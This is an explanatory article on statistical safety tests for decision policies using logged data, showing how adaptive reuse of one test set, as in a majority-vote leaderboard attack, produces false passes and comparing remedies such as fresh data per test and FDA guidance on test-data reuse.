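# Reusing One Batch of Logged Data for Many Policy Safety Tests

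## Logged data, safety tests and what a confidence level promises

A decision policy is a rule for choosing actions based on observations, possibly with some randomness. The rule a website uses to pick an advertisement for each visitor is a policy, and so is the formula a person with type 1 diabetes uses to calculate an insulin dose before a meal. A new policy may be worse than the one it replaces, and running it to find out can be expensive or dangerous. One alternative is to test the new policy on records of what happened under the old one. A statistical test on these records is used to decide whether to deploy the new policy, with a stated limit on the risk of approving a bad one.

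Records are expensive, so organizations tend to test many policies on one batch, and whoever proposes the policies tends to learn from the earlier results. The stated limit then no longer holds. Researchers have suggested collecting fresh data for every test, reporting only pass or fail and applying a correction, adding noise to the results, or fixing the set of policies in advance. Another option is to make no correction, on the view that the damage is small in practice. Comparing these options requires knowing what a single test does and what its confidence level means.

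### Policies, trajectories and importance weights

The log is a fixed batch of n trajectories. A trajectory is one recorded episode, with its observations, actions and rewards in order. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) simulates insulin dosing with one day per trajectory. The behavior policy is the one that was running when the log was recorded, and a candidate policy is one that somebody proposes to deploy and submits for testing. A trajectory's return, R, is its total reward, conveniently rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is the return it would earn on average.

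The log shows the consequences only of the actions that the behavior policy took. A candidate would take some of those actions more often and others less often, so the plain average of the recorded returns estimates the wrong quantity. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, correct for this with importance sampling, an older technique that multiplies each return by a ratio of probabilities:

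importance-weighted return = R × [π(a₁|s₁) / π_b(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) / π_b(a_T|s_T)]

Here s₁, …, s_T are the observations in the trajectory and a₁, …, a_T are the recorded actions. π(a|s) is the probability that the candidate takes action a after observing s, and π_b(a|s) is that probability for the behavior policy. The importance weight is the product of the ratios π(a_t|s_t)/π_b(a_t|s_t) over all steps t. It gives more weight to trajectories that are more likely under the candidate than under the behavior policy, and less to those that are less likely.

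For example, a web page shows each visitor either advertisement A or advertisement B. The behavior policy shows A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and the candidate reverses these probabilities. A visitor who saw A gets the weight 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and a visitor who saw B gets 0.8/0.2 = 4. If A earns 0.5 on average and B earns 0.6, the candidate's true value is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.58. In the log, 80% of visitors saw A and contribute 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 on average, while 20% saw B and contribute 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. The estimate therefore averages 0.8 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 2.4 = 0.58, which is the true value, even though the candidate has never run.

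This works only if the behavior policy sometimes takes every action that the candidate might take. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to the choice between treating and not treating a patient, and assumes a known minimum probability for each option. If the behavior policy never takes an action, the log has no information about that action. In the setting of Thomas and colleagues, returns are never negative, so the missing trajectories can only make the estimate too low on average, which is the safe direction for an error.

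### From an estimate to a safety test

The average of n importance-weighted returns (scores, for short) is a noisy estimate of the candidate's value. To account for the noise, a safety test uses the data to compute a lower confidence bound, which exceeds the true value with probability at most δ. The candidate passes if this bound is at least a set baseline, often the estimated value of the current policy. A false pass occurs when a policy passes but its true value is below the baseline.

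Hoeffding's inequality is the simplest way to get such a bound. If n independent scores all lie between 0 and 1, the probability that their average exceeds its expected value by τ or more is at most exp(−2nτ²), whatever the shape of the distribution.

All the comparisons that follow use the same example. Scores lie in [0,1], and a candidate passes if its estimate exceeds the baseline by more than the margin τ = 0.05. A policy whose true value is below the baseline can pass only if its estimate is more than 0.05 too high, so with n trajectories the probability of a false pass is at most exp(−2n × 0.0025). Setting this bound to 0.05 gives n = ln(20)/0.005, or about 600 trajectories. The same rule can be written as a lower confidence bound, which subtracts √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) from the estimate. With 600 trajectories and δ = 0.05, this subtracts about 0.05.

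The calculation limits only false passes. A policy that truly beats the baseline by 0.05 is exactly at the threshold and will fail about half the time. A policy that truly beats it by 0.10 has at least a 95% chance of passing, by the same inequality.

Importance-weighted scores can exceed 1, because the weights average 1 and some must be larger whenever the candidate differs from the behavior policy on the recorded decisions. For scores that span a range of width b, the bound becomes exp(−2nτ²/b²), and the required number of trajectories grows by a factor of b². In the advertising example, a visitor who saw B can score as much as 4, so b = 4 and the test needs 16 times the data, about 9,600 trajectories. With ten such decisions in a row, the largest weight is 4¹⁰, which is over a million, and b² is over a trillion. Sawarni and colleagues multiply their scores by a constant that brings them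 into [0,1], but this does not reduce the data needed, because it shrinks the expected score and the margin that the test has to detect by the same constant.

In an extreme case, Thomas and colleagues evaluated a policy for mountain car, a standard simulated task in which a car with a weak engine has to get out of a valley, on 100,000 trajectories of 20 steps. The average score was 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but the largest possible score was over a billion. Hoeffding's inequality therefore gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000, for a quantity that cannot be negative. To fix this, they capped each score at a threshold, which raised the bound to 0.154. Capping can only lower the expected score, so a lower bound for the capped scores is also a valid lower bound for the policy's value. They still needed 2 million trajectories, in a simulation built from a large company's website data,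 to show at 95% confidence that a policy with an expected rate of about 0.086 clicks per visitor beat one with a rate of 0.0765.

Other bounds need less data but make stronger assumptions. A companion paper, *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), compares the capped bound with Student's t-test and with the bootstrap, which estimates the noise by resampling the data. On simulated scores with a long upper tail and a permitted error rate of 5%, the capped bound made no errors in 100,000 trials, which suggests it was far too cautious. The bootstrap's error rate stayed close to 5%, but neither it nor the t-test comes with a guarantee for every distribution. Some tests avoid importance weights altogether. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) tests language models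 on a stored set of prompts. The candidate model can generate new answers to these prompts, and a trained cost model scores how harmful the answers are.

The running example is therefore an easy case, and its absolute numbers are too small for most real logs. Its ratios are more robust because, under Hoeffding's inequality, the factor b² multiplies the data requirement for both one test and a hundred tests, so it cancels.

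### Searching on one part of the data, testing on another

A program usually finds a candidate policy by comparing many policies on logged data and keeping the most promising one. If the program then tests that policy on the same data, the confidence level is wrong. Thomas and colleagues show this with a search over two policies. Each test wrongly passes a bad policy with probability up to δ, and the whole procedure errs if either test does, so its error rate can reach 2δ. For a search over a finite set of policies, Thomas and colleagues (2019) give a worst-case error rate of δ times the number of policies, up to a maximum of 1. With δ = 0.05, twenty policies are enough to reach that maximum.

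The standard remedy is to split the log into one part for the search and another that stays untouched until there is a single candidate to test. Thomas and colleagues used a fifth of the trajectories for the search and the rest for the test. The guarantee then holds for any search method, and the only condition, according to UMass Amherst's tutorial *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, which covers this family of algorithms, is that the search must not use the test data. A poor search wastes effort on candidates that fail the test, but it does not change the risk of a false pass.

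Why this is enough takes only a few lines to prove, and Chittepu and colleagues set the argument out for their language models. Once the candidate is fixed, each item in the test part yields one score by the same calculation. The items are independent draws from one distribution, so the scores are too, and each has the right expected value. These are the conditions that a confidence bound on an average requires. (The t-test, which they use in their main results, also needs the average to be roughly normal; Hoeffding's inequality needs bounded scores instead.)

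The search part of the data, by contrast, makes whichever candidate the search selects look better than it is. In the tutorial from UMass Amherst, the program predicts during the search whether a candidate will pass the safety test. It doubles the width of the confidence interval for this prediction because it would otherwise tend to predict a pass too often. The authors call the doubling a hack. It affects only how often candidates pass, since the actual test uses the ordinary interval on the other data.

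### What δ covers

The probability δ refers to the draw of the test data. A particular policy is fixed, and its true value either reaches the baseline or does not, so the probability that it is safe is either 0 or 1, as Thomas and colleagues point out in the supplement to the 2019 paper. They interpret the guarantee through a thought experiment in which someone draws many complete data sets from the same source and runs the whole procedure on each. At most a fraction of roughly δ of these runs should return a policy that violates the requirement.

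The share of bad policies among those that pass can therefore be much higher than δ. Suppose a proposer submits 1,000 policies, all slightly worse than the baseline, and each gets its own fresh log and its own test at δ = 0.05. On average, at most 50 will pass, and all of those will be false passes even though every test performed as specified. How trustworthy a pass is also depends on how good the submitted policies are, which δ does not measure.

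The guarantee depends on the environment staying as it was when the data were logged. Thomas and colleagues note that their bounds become approximate if the environment changes, and Chittepu and colleagues say the same of changes in prompts, since users may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection. Collecting more data under the old conditions would not fix this. The second condition, which is central to the discussion below, is that neither a person nor a program may use the test data to choose the candidate policy.

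### One test, a fixed list of tests, and adaptive reuse

The running example needs 600 trajectories to test one candidate once. Now suppose there are 100 candidates and a single log. A proposer submits the candidates, and a tester holds the log and reports the results. Each may be a person or a program.

The 5% can refer to either of two risks. The per-test risk is the probability of a false pass in a given test, and the whole-sequence risk is the probability of at least one false pass in the series. If a hundred independent tests of bad policies each have a false-pass probability of exactly 5%, the probability of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Either risk is a reasonable one to limit. Thomas and colleagues state the guarantee for each iteration of Daedalus, their algorithm for repeated policy improvement. An organization for which a single bad deployment would be a disaster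 will care more about the whole-sequence risk.

If the proposer writes down all 100 candidates before the tester opens the log, the union bound controls the whole-sequence risk. The probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the individual tests' error probabilities. For a total of 5%, each test may have a risk of 0.05%, and Hoeffding's inequality then requires ln(2,000)/0.005, or 1,521 trajectories, about two and a half times as many as a single test at 5% risk. In general, k tests need ln(k/δ)/(2τ²) trajectories, where δ is now the whole-sequence risk, so each tenfold increase in the number of tests adds only about 460.

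All 100 tests use the same trajectories, so their errors are far from independent. If the log happens to make one candidate look better than it is, it will do the same for similar candidates. The union bound still holds when errors overlap, though it becomes looser. For two errors, the probability of at least one is the sum of their probabilities minus the probability that both occur, so the sum is always at least as large as the probability it bounds.

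Corrections of this kind are common. Sawarni and colleagues train one candidate for each value on a short preset list of settings, test them in turn on a shared test set with δ divided by the number of candidates, and return the first that passes. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions at δ = 0.05, the error rate stayed at or below 5%. Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, test policies that choose follow-up actions from medical images, and divide a total allowance of 5% among all policies and patient groups. One group, with a rare skin cancer, had 42 cases in the test data and no serious errors. At the corrected level of about 0.0037% per test, the upper bound on its error rate was still 21.6%, against about 7% for one uncorrected test at 5%. The correction roughly tripled the bound, but the sample was too small to meet their 5% limit on the error rate even without it.

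Li and Yu freeze their set of policies before they look at any test outcome, and they warn that adding candidates after seeing failures "would require a new validity argument". "Fixed" here means chosen without regard to the test data. The candidates may depend on the search data in any way, and there may be very many of them, as long as the tester counts them.

Adaptive reuse breaks this condition. The tester reports a result, the proposer uses it to design the next candidate, and the tester runs that candidate on the same log. The second candidate now depends on random variation in the log, and its estimate may be biased upward. Hoeffding's inequality no longer covers it, because the inequality applies to a policy chosen without reference to the scores. A union bound over only the tests that took place does not fix the problem. A different draw of the log would have changed the first result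 and therefore the later candidates, so there is no fixed list of 100 errors whose probabilities can be added. A valid sum would have to include every policy the proposer might have submitted under some draw of the log, and that number can be vastly larger than 100.

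## How earlier test results bias later tests

A candidate policy that depends on the log can score well because it fits chance patterns in that log. One result usually biases a later test very little, but a proposer who combines many earlier results can get a worthless policy past a 95% test. The clearest example is a log in which all policies have the same true value, because any score above that value is error.

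### A log with nothing to learn

A website flipped a fair coin to decide whether to show each of 1,000 visitors advertisement A or B. A policy observes a visitor's profile, which is different for every visitor. Exactly 500 visitors clicked, for a reward of 1 each, and the others earned 0. The advertisement does not affect who clicks, and half of all visitors click, so every policy has a true value of 0.5.

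A policy here is a rule that assigns A or B to every possible profile. If its choice for a visitor matches the advertisement the visitor saw, the importance weight is 1/0.5 = 2, and otherwise it is 0. A visitor therefore adds to the estimate only if the visitor clicked and the policy's choice matches. With M matches among the 500 visitors who clicked, the estimate is 2M/1,000, or M/500, which is the share of clicks for which the policy's choice matches the coin flip.

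The scores range from 0 to 2, so b = 2, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% lower bound that is 2 × √(ln(20)/2,000) = 0.077 below the estimate. The bound exceeds the true value of 0.5 only if the estimate is above 0.577. For a policy chosen without using the log, this happens in at most 5% of logs.

### A vote among 101 random policies

The proposer has no data and no knowledge of advertising. It creates each of 101 policies by picking A or B at random for every profile. The tester evaluates all 101 policies on the log and reports only whether each estimate is above 0.5.

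For a random policy, M behaves like the number of heads in 500 coin tosses. It averages 250, with a standard deviation of √(500/4) = 11.2, and its average distance from 250 is about 8.9. If a policy does not score above 0.5, the proposer reverses it by swapping its A and B picks. The reversed policy matches the coin on the other 500 − M clicks, so its estimate is 1 minus the old one. After the reversals, every policy has at least 250 matches. The average is 258.9, which gives an estimate of 0.518, far below 0.577.

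The proposer now submits one more policy. For each profile, it picks the advertisement that most of the 101 adjusted policies would pick. On each click, an adjusted policy agrees with the coin with probability 0.5178, independently of the other policies. The number that agree therefore averages 101 × 0.5178 = 52.3, with a standard deviation of 5.0. The new policy agrees with the coin if at least 51 of them do, which has probability about 0.64.

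The vote thus matches about 320 of the 500 clicks. Its estimated value is 0.64, with a lower bound of 0.56, but its true value is still 0.5. If the baseline is 0.52, for instance, the vote passes when it should fail. The estimate's standard deviation across logs is less than 0.02, so the lower bound exceeds the true value in almost every log, although it should do so in no more than 5%.

Testing the vote on new visitors would reveal the error, because it would match only about half of their clicks. Their profiles are not in the log, so the vote's choices for them are as random as coin tosses. On the original log, the coin tosses that determine the vote's score also helped determine the vote. For a fixed policy, the expected score per visitor is 0.5, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average is likely to stray from it. That limit doesn't apply to the vote, whose expected score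 per visitor in the log is 0.64.

### Why the small biases add up

On each click, each adjusted policy leans only 1.8 percentage points toward the advertisement that the coin picked, but all 101 lean the same way, and the rest of their choices are independent noise. With k policies, the lean adds about 0.018k votes to the correct side, and the noise has a standard deviation of about √k/2 votes. The ratio of lean to noise is 0.036√k, which grows with k. For 101 policies it is 0.36, which raises the probability of a match from 50% to 64%.

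A larger log shrinks the overestimate but does not restore the lower bound's 95% coverage. When k is small compared with n, the vote's estimate is too high by about 0.45 × √(k/n). Hoeffding's margin, 2.45/√n, shrinks at the same rate as n grows, so the two are equal at about 30 policies whatever the size of the log. With a million visitors, a vote among 30 random policies would be overestimated by only 0.0025, but its lower bound would still be above its true value about half the time.

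The table gives average results for the log of 1,000 visitors. The last column divides δ = 0.05 by the number of tests, including the test of the vote.

| Random policies in the vote | Estimate for the vote | 95% lower bound | Lower bound corrected for the number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| 31 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 101 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 401 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
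| 1,001 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

The true value is 0.5 in every row.

Picking the best of the 101 random policies produces a much smaller error. The highest of the 101 estimates averages about 0.556, which puts its lower bound at 0.48. In the university lecture *Adaptive Data Analysis*, Smith and Ullman (2025) compare the same two strategies for classifiers on random labels. In their example with 1,000 data points and 100 submissions, a weighted vote scores about 0.10 too high. The error in the advertising log is larger, at 0.14, mainly because only the 500 visitors who clicked provide any information.

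### The leaderboard attack

The majority vote is a version of an attack on machine learning competitions from Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* (2015). Participants in these competitions predict hidden labels, and a public leaderboard scores each submission on some of them. The attacker submits k random lists of zeros and ones, keeps those with an error rate of at most one half, and submits their majority vote. The hidden labels play the same role as the coin tosses for the visitors who clicked.

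Their attacker differs only in discarding the poor submissions instead of reversing them. In the advertising log, discarding them would leave about 50 policies and an estimate of 0.60. Reversal uses all 101, because a policy that disagrees with the coin unusually often is as informative as one that agrees unusually often.

Blum and Hardt prove that, with probability at least 2/3, the vote's measured error rate is below one half by at least a constant times √(k/n). The attack works even if the scores are accurate only to within 1/√n. The competition platform Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, which would stop this attack only on leaderboards with more than ten billion labels. Blum and Hardt also simulated a competition with 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 determined the leaderboard. As the number of submissions grew, the vote's error rate fell well below one half on the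 leaderboard labels but stayed close to one half on the other 8,000.

The harmful step in this attack, combining submissions based on their test scores, is common in practice, even though nobody would seriously submit random policies. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, note that a refined version of the attack combines its submissions by essentially the same rule as AdaBoost, a standard method for combining many weak classifiers into an accurate one. AdaBoost applies the rule to training data, where it is legitimate. A proposer who merges high-scoring policies into the next candidate does something similar with the test data.

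Other routine methods have the same effect. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) consider an analyst who wants a weighted combination of d measurements with a high average. The analyst checks whether each measurement's average in the data is positive or negative and gives it a weight of the same sign, with all weights equal in size. If the measurements are pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, every combination has a true average of zero. The analyst's combination nevertheless averages √(2d/(πn)) on the n data points used to choose the weights, which is 0.25 for 100 measurements and 1,000 data points. *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, an overview by the same group, describes an older example called Freedman's paradox. An analyst fits an equation to many unrelated variables, drops those that look insignificant, and refits the rest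 to the same data. The second fit then shows significant relationships where none exist.

### The general model and its error rates

*Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) describes the structure these cases share as an exchange between an analyst, here called the proposer, and a mechanism, here called the tester. The tester holds n independent draws from an unknown distribution. The proposer asks k questions about the distribution, one at a time, and each may depend on all earlier questions and answers. The proposer sees the answers but not the data.

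Each question is a statistical query, a request for the average of a function with values between 0 and 1 over the whole distribution. In a policy test, the function takes a trajectory and returns its importance-weighted return divided by b, the largest possible score. Its average over the distribution is the policy's value divided by b. The usual tester answers with the average over the log. In the examples so far, the tester reported even less. In the advertising case, for example, the proposer learned only whether each average was above or below 0.5.

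Smith (2017), in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, measures the tester's error as the largest gap, over the whole series, between an answer and the true average it estimates. A tester is accurate to within τ if this gap is at most τ with probability at least 1 − δ, for every distribution and every proposer. This accuracy is enough for a whole sequence of safety tests with margin τ, because a false pass requires an estimate more than τ too high.

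For k queries fixed in advance, the union bound gives the same result as for a fixed list of tests, except for a factor of 2 that covers errors in both directions:

τ = √(ln(2k/δ)/(2n)),

so the error grows as √(log k / n). If the queries are adaptive, the error of raw averages can grow as √(k/n). The logarithm is gone, and this makes a great difference to the data requirement. To keep the error below τ, Bassily and colleagues note, the tester needs a number of trajectories on the order of log(k)/τ² for fixed queries and k/τ² for adaptive ones. Doubling the number of tests adds a constant amount in the fixed case and doubles the requirement in the adaptive case.

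The proposer can do this harm in only two rounds of queries. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2024) defines a round as a batch of queries that the proposer could write down before seeing any of their answers. With two rounds, the rate is already √(k/n), and it is tight up to a constant factor if the tester rounds off the averages suitably. The majority vote uses two rounds, one for the 101 random policies and one for the vote. Allowing the proposer to change course only once would therefore not prevent the failure.

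Without rounding, the error can be far worse. Smith describes a first query whose average encodes the entire data set in its low-order digits. The second query averages a function that is 1 on every recorded data point and 0 elsewhere, so its average on the data is 1, while its true average can be close to 0. In the advertising log, a proposer who knew all the coin tosses could submit a policy that matched every click, with an estimate of 1 and a true value of 0.5. Reading the tosses from one score would take a specially designed policy and hundreds of digits, so this is mostly a reason to round. But Dwork and colleagues point out that ordinary averages can also reveal the data. A number of fixed queries proportional to n is enough to reconstruct nearly all of it, and one further query can then exploit the reconstruction.

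All these rates are for the worst case, because the definition has to cover every proposer, including one that tries to mislead the tester. Someone who makes a few sensible changes between tests may cause hardly any error. Even so, testers who report raw results have no guarantee of the usual strength unless they know something about how the proposer works.

### Why counting the tests is not enough

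Dividing δ by 102, as if the 102 policies in the example were a fixed list, corrects too little. Each test then has an error probability of 0.05/102, and the margin grows from 0.077 to 2 × √(ln(2,040)/2,000) = 0.123. This lowers the vote's lower bound from 0.56 to 0.52, which is still above its true value. The shortfall grows with more policies, as the last column of the table shows, because the margin grows only with the square root of the logarithm of k, while the vote's error at first grows with the square root of k.

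The correction leaves out the votes that the proposer would have submitted on other draws of the log. Each of the 101 reports could have gone either way, so there are 2¹⁰¹ possible sets of reports, and each set leads the proposer to its own vote. The tester sees only the vote that the actual log's reports lead to, and this way of selecting a vote produces one that fits the log well. In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork and colleagues describe this as a hidden multiple-comparisons problem and call it the "garden of forking paths", a name they take from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken.

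A union bound over all 2¹⁰¹ possible votes is valid because that list does not depend on the log. It requires a margin of 2 × √((ln(20) + 101 × ln(2))/2,000), which is 0.38, so the vote's lower bound is 0.26, below 0.5. The tester would need about 24 times as much data, or some 24,400 visitors, to bring the margin back to 0.077. The number of possible votes doubles with each additional report, so its logarithm is proportional to k and the margin grows as √(k/n), the same rate as the attack's actual error. The valid correction is too large by a factor of less than three in this example, but no correction that grows only with log k could be enough.

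The calculation was possible because the proposer followed a known rule and received one of two answers each time. If the tester had reported the actual estimates instead, each could have taken any of 501 values, giving 501¹⁰¹ possible sets of reports. The same union bound would then require a margin of 1.12, which is useless for a value between 0 and 1. The union bound also relies on the proposer using nothing from the log except the reports. An analyst who has looked at some of the test trajectories has many more possible next steps than the reports alone would allow.

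Splitting the log into a search part and a test part protects only the first candidate from this bias. Smith notes that once the proposer uses a result from the test part to design the next candidate, the later tests depend on that data as well. In the advertising example, the proposer never searched any data, and the 101 reports alone were enough to cause the bias.

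## The case for fresh data at every test

A tester can avoid adaptive reuse by testing each candidate on trajectories that played no part in any earlier test. Splitting a log once achieves this only for the first candidate, so each later candidate needs a new test set.

### Why unused data is enough

Suppose a proposer has seen 99 earlier results and submits a hundredth candidate, which the tester evaluates on 600 new trajectories. Given everything that happened before the tester opened the new data, including the scores the proposer saw, the candidate is a fixed policy. The guarantee for a single test on untouched data therefore applies, and the probability of a false pass is at most 5%. This is true for any history, so the limit holds whether the proposer is careful, careless or malicious.

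The vote among 101 random policies, for instance, would almost certainly fail a test on 1,000 new visitors. It would need an estimate of almost 0.60 to pass against a baseline of 0.52, and the chance of that is less than 1 in 1,000.

The tester can also publish the estimate, the lower bound and the test trajectories, because no later test will use those trajectories. They are still of some use after the test, since the tester can give them to the proposer as search data.

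*Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) points out that using a fresh part of the data for each analysis makes the analysis non-adaptive, so the tight confidence intervals of classical statistics apply. This helps in policy tests, where bounds that hold for every distribution are very loose. On mountain car, the capped bound of Thomas and colleagues needed 900 trajectories to approve an improvement, or 400 with a more cautious search for candidates. On their simulated tasks, the bootstrap could approve an improvement with as few as 50, although its 5% error rate is only approximate.

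Separate test sets also make it less likely that several errors occur together. In *Data Gluttony*, Dale, Rodu and colleagues (2025) simulated trials of seven useless treatments 10,000 times, both with one shared control group and with a separate control group for each treatment. About 5% of the comparisons gave a false positive in both designs. At least one false positive occurred in 23% of runs with the shared group and 31% with separate groups. But three or more false positives occurred in 292 runs with the shared group and only 39 with separate groups. An organization that can survive one bad deployment but not several at once therefore has reason to prefer separate data, even though the chance of at least one error is higher.

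A second simulation by Dale and colleagues is closer to a sequence of policy tests. Two groups of patients had identical survival, and a study compared them at one year and at five years. When the first comparison wrongly found a difference, the second repeated the error 85% of the time because it used the same patients. With different patients, it would have done so only 5% of the time. Likewise, a policy that passes by luck will probably pass again on the same log after a minor change, so the second pass adds almost no evidence.

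To count as unused, data must be independent of the earlier data, and new records are not always independent. In *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020) describe recommendation systems at the software company Adobe. They treat all of a user's visits as one trajectory and put each user in only one of the training, validation and test sets. If they had divided the data by visit, the same person could have influenced both the choice of a policy and its test.

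### Daedalus, step by step

Daedalus, the algorithm by Thomas and colleagues, is a full procedure of this kind. It automates both the proposer and the tester:

1. The program starts with an empty training set, an empty test set and a list of approved policies that contains only the initial policy.
2. It picks the approved policy with the highest estimated value on the training set and runs it to collect a batch of trajectories.
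3. It adds one-fifth of the batch to the training set and four-fifths to the test set.
4. It uses the training set to find a single candidate, the policy with the highest predicted value among those it expects to pass the test. If it expects none to pass, it takes the one with the highest predicted lower bound.
5. It computes the candidate's lower confidence bound on the test set. The candidate passes if the bound is at least the baseline.
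6. If the candidate passes, and its estimated value on the training set is higher than that of every approved policy, the program adds it to the list and empties the test set. Otherwise it changes neither.
7. It returns to step 2.

The program empties the test set after a successful candidate because that result affects what happens next. The new policy will usually collect the next batch, part of that batch goes into the training set, and the training set determines the next candidate. The old test trajectories have therefore helped to choose the next candidate, and testing it on them would be adaptive reuse. (For practical use, Thomas and colleagues recommend a variant, Daedalus2, that skips this step.)

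After a failure, the program changes nothing except to collect more data. It searches for the next candidate using only the training set, as it would have without the test. Until a candidate succeeds, the list of candidates therefore depends only on the training data, as if the program had written it down before opening the test set. The lower bound for each policy on the list has its usual error probability, and the union bound covers the whole list. The same reasoning applies to a candidate that passes but does not beat the approved policies on the training set, because the program ignores that pass.

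A failure therefore wastes less data than it would if every test needed a new set. With batches of 750 trajectories, the program tests its first candidate on 600. If that candidate fails, the program tests the second on 1,200, and if that fails too, it tests the third on 1,800. The margin at δ = 0.05 per test shrinks from 0.05 to 0.035 and then to 0.029. This works only if nobody acts on the failures. If an engineer sees that a candidate missed the baseline by 0.01 and adjusts the search in response, the next candidate depends on the test set, and the tester can no longer treat it as part of a list fixed by the training data.

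Besides the guarantee for each iteration, the paper originally gave min{1, 2δ} as the upper limit on the probability of approving at least one bad policy in k iterations. With δ = 0.05, that limit would be 10% even over a thousand iterations. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected it to min{1, kδ}. The corrected limit had already appeared in his doctoral thesis and follows from Boole's inequality (the union bound).

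Thomas adds that this limit may not be tight. If the iterations were independent, the risk would be at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ. But they all rely on the same training set, and he leaves open whether this smaller limit still holds. For 20 iterations at δ = 5%, the two limits are 100% and 64%. For 100 iterations at δ = 0.05%, they are 5% and 4.88%, so the difference matters little to a tester who keeps the total risk low.

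If every test used new trajectories, the smaller limit would hold despite the shared training set. Each test would have at most a probability δ of a false pass, whatever had happened before, so the probability of no false passes in k tests would be at least (1 − δ)^k. This argument does not cover Daedalus, because its successive tests after a failure share test trajectories as well as training data.

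### What a hundred tests cost

In the running example, 100 tests on separate data need 100 × 600 = 60,000 trajectories at 5% risk per test. Keeping the risk at 5% across the whole sequence takes 100 × 1,521, or about 152,000. If the list of candidates were fixed in advance, all 100 tests could share a single set of 1,521. In general, k tests on separate data need k × ln(k/δ)/(2τ²) trajectories, where δ is the whole-sequence risk, so the total grows slightly faster than k.

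Collecting fresh data for every test is more practical when trajectories arrive quickly. A website with 10,000 visitors a day would collect 60,000 trajectories in six days. A patient who contributes one a day, as in the insulin simulation, would need 164 years. According to *Generalization for Adaptively-chosen Estimators via Stable Median* (2017), data splitting had until recently been the only approach known to be safe in general, but it requires a prohibitive amount of data for analyses with multiple adaptive steps. Adding noise is an alternative, but *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* reports that its proven guarantees beat those of splitting only when the data set and the number of adaptive rounds are both large.

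The tester also needs much less data if the proposer submits candidates in batches. Candidates in the same batch cannot depend on one another's results, so they can share a test set, and only each new round requires fresh data. If the 100 candidates come in four rounds of 25, four sets of 1,521 trajectories keep the whole-sequence risk at 5%, for a total of 6,084 trajectories instead of 152,000.

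Liu and colleagues ran an experiment with this structure. They first measured how strongly each of 400 attributes correlates with a label, then asked one more question that depended on the answers. Raw averages gave a large error on the last question, and data splitting gave the smallest error of the methods they compared. Splitting the data into two parts is enough for all 401 questions, because only the last depends on earlier answers. Liu and colleagues are developing software that estimates the number of rounds from an analysis program's code, which would help a tester whose proposer is a program. With human proposers, the tester would have to enforce the rounds by withholding all results until a batch is complete.

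### New data or parts of one log

"Fresh data" can mean new trajectories or an untouched part of an existing log. The proof is the same for both, but the practical limits differ.

A log that already exists can be divided immediately. In the version Smith describes, the tester knows the number of tests k in advance and cuts the log into k equal parts. *Adaptive Data Analysis for Growing Data* (2024) gives a guarantee for parts of any sizes fixed in advance, as long as the error probabilities of the separate tests add up to the total allowance. It applies the same method to data that arrive over time. The sizes must be fixed in advance because a tester who keeps adding trajectories until a candidate passes is effectively running many tests.

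A tester who does not know k can still limit the whole-sequence risk by giving each test a smaller share of the allowed risk δ than the test before it. If test number j gets a risk of δ/(j(j+1)), the shares add up to at most δ however many tests are run. In the running example, the first test needs 738 trajectories and the hundredth about 2,440. A hundred tests need about 206,000 in total, about a third more than if the tester had known k in advance.

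New trajectories have two advantages over parts of an old log. They reflect current conditions, whereas all parts of an old log become outdated together. They can also come from a better policy. If the data-collecting policy is close to the candidate, the importance weights stay near 1 and the bounds are tighter. With 200 trajectories on mountain car, Thomas and colleagues reached an average return of about 0.6 from a single batch with the t-test or the bootstrap, but between 0.7 and 0.86 when the program kept updating the policy that collected the data. They attribute the gain to data from better and better policies. Those runs used Daedalus2, so they do not show how much of the gain would remain if the program emptied the test set after every success.

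### The FDA's advice on reusing test data

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addressed this question in two non-binding 2022 documents on software that marks possible abnormalities in medical images. Developers improve such software repeatedly, and images with a confirmed diagnosis are hard to obtain. *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* covers tests of the software alone, and *Clinical Performance Assessment* covers tests of clinicians who use it.

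The FDA acknowledges that data are difficult to acquire, but warns that an algorithm may "implicitly or explicitly become tuned to the test data" through repeated use. It encourages developers to evaluate new or modified algorithms on newly acquired, independent cases, and it discourages repeated use of test data. A developer who wants to reuse cases anyway should show that this does not introduce unreasonable bias. The FDA recommends several controls for this situation:

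- The developer draws the test cases at random from a larger database that grows over time, and retires cases from outdated equipment or imaging protocols.
- Each case has a small, fixed limit on the number of times the developer may use it.
- A firewall keeps everyone outside the assessment team, and especially the algorithm's developers, away from the data. They receive only summary results.
- A log records who used the data, under what conditions and with what results, including results that the developer never reported to the FDA.

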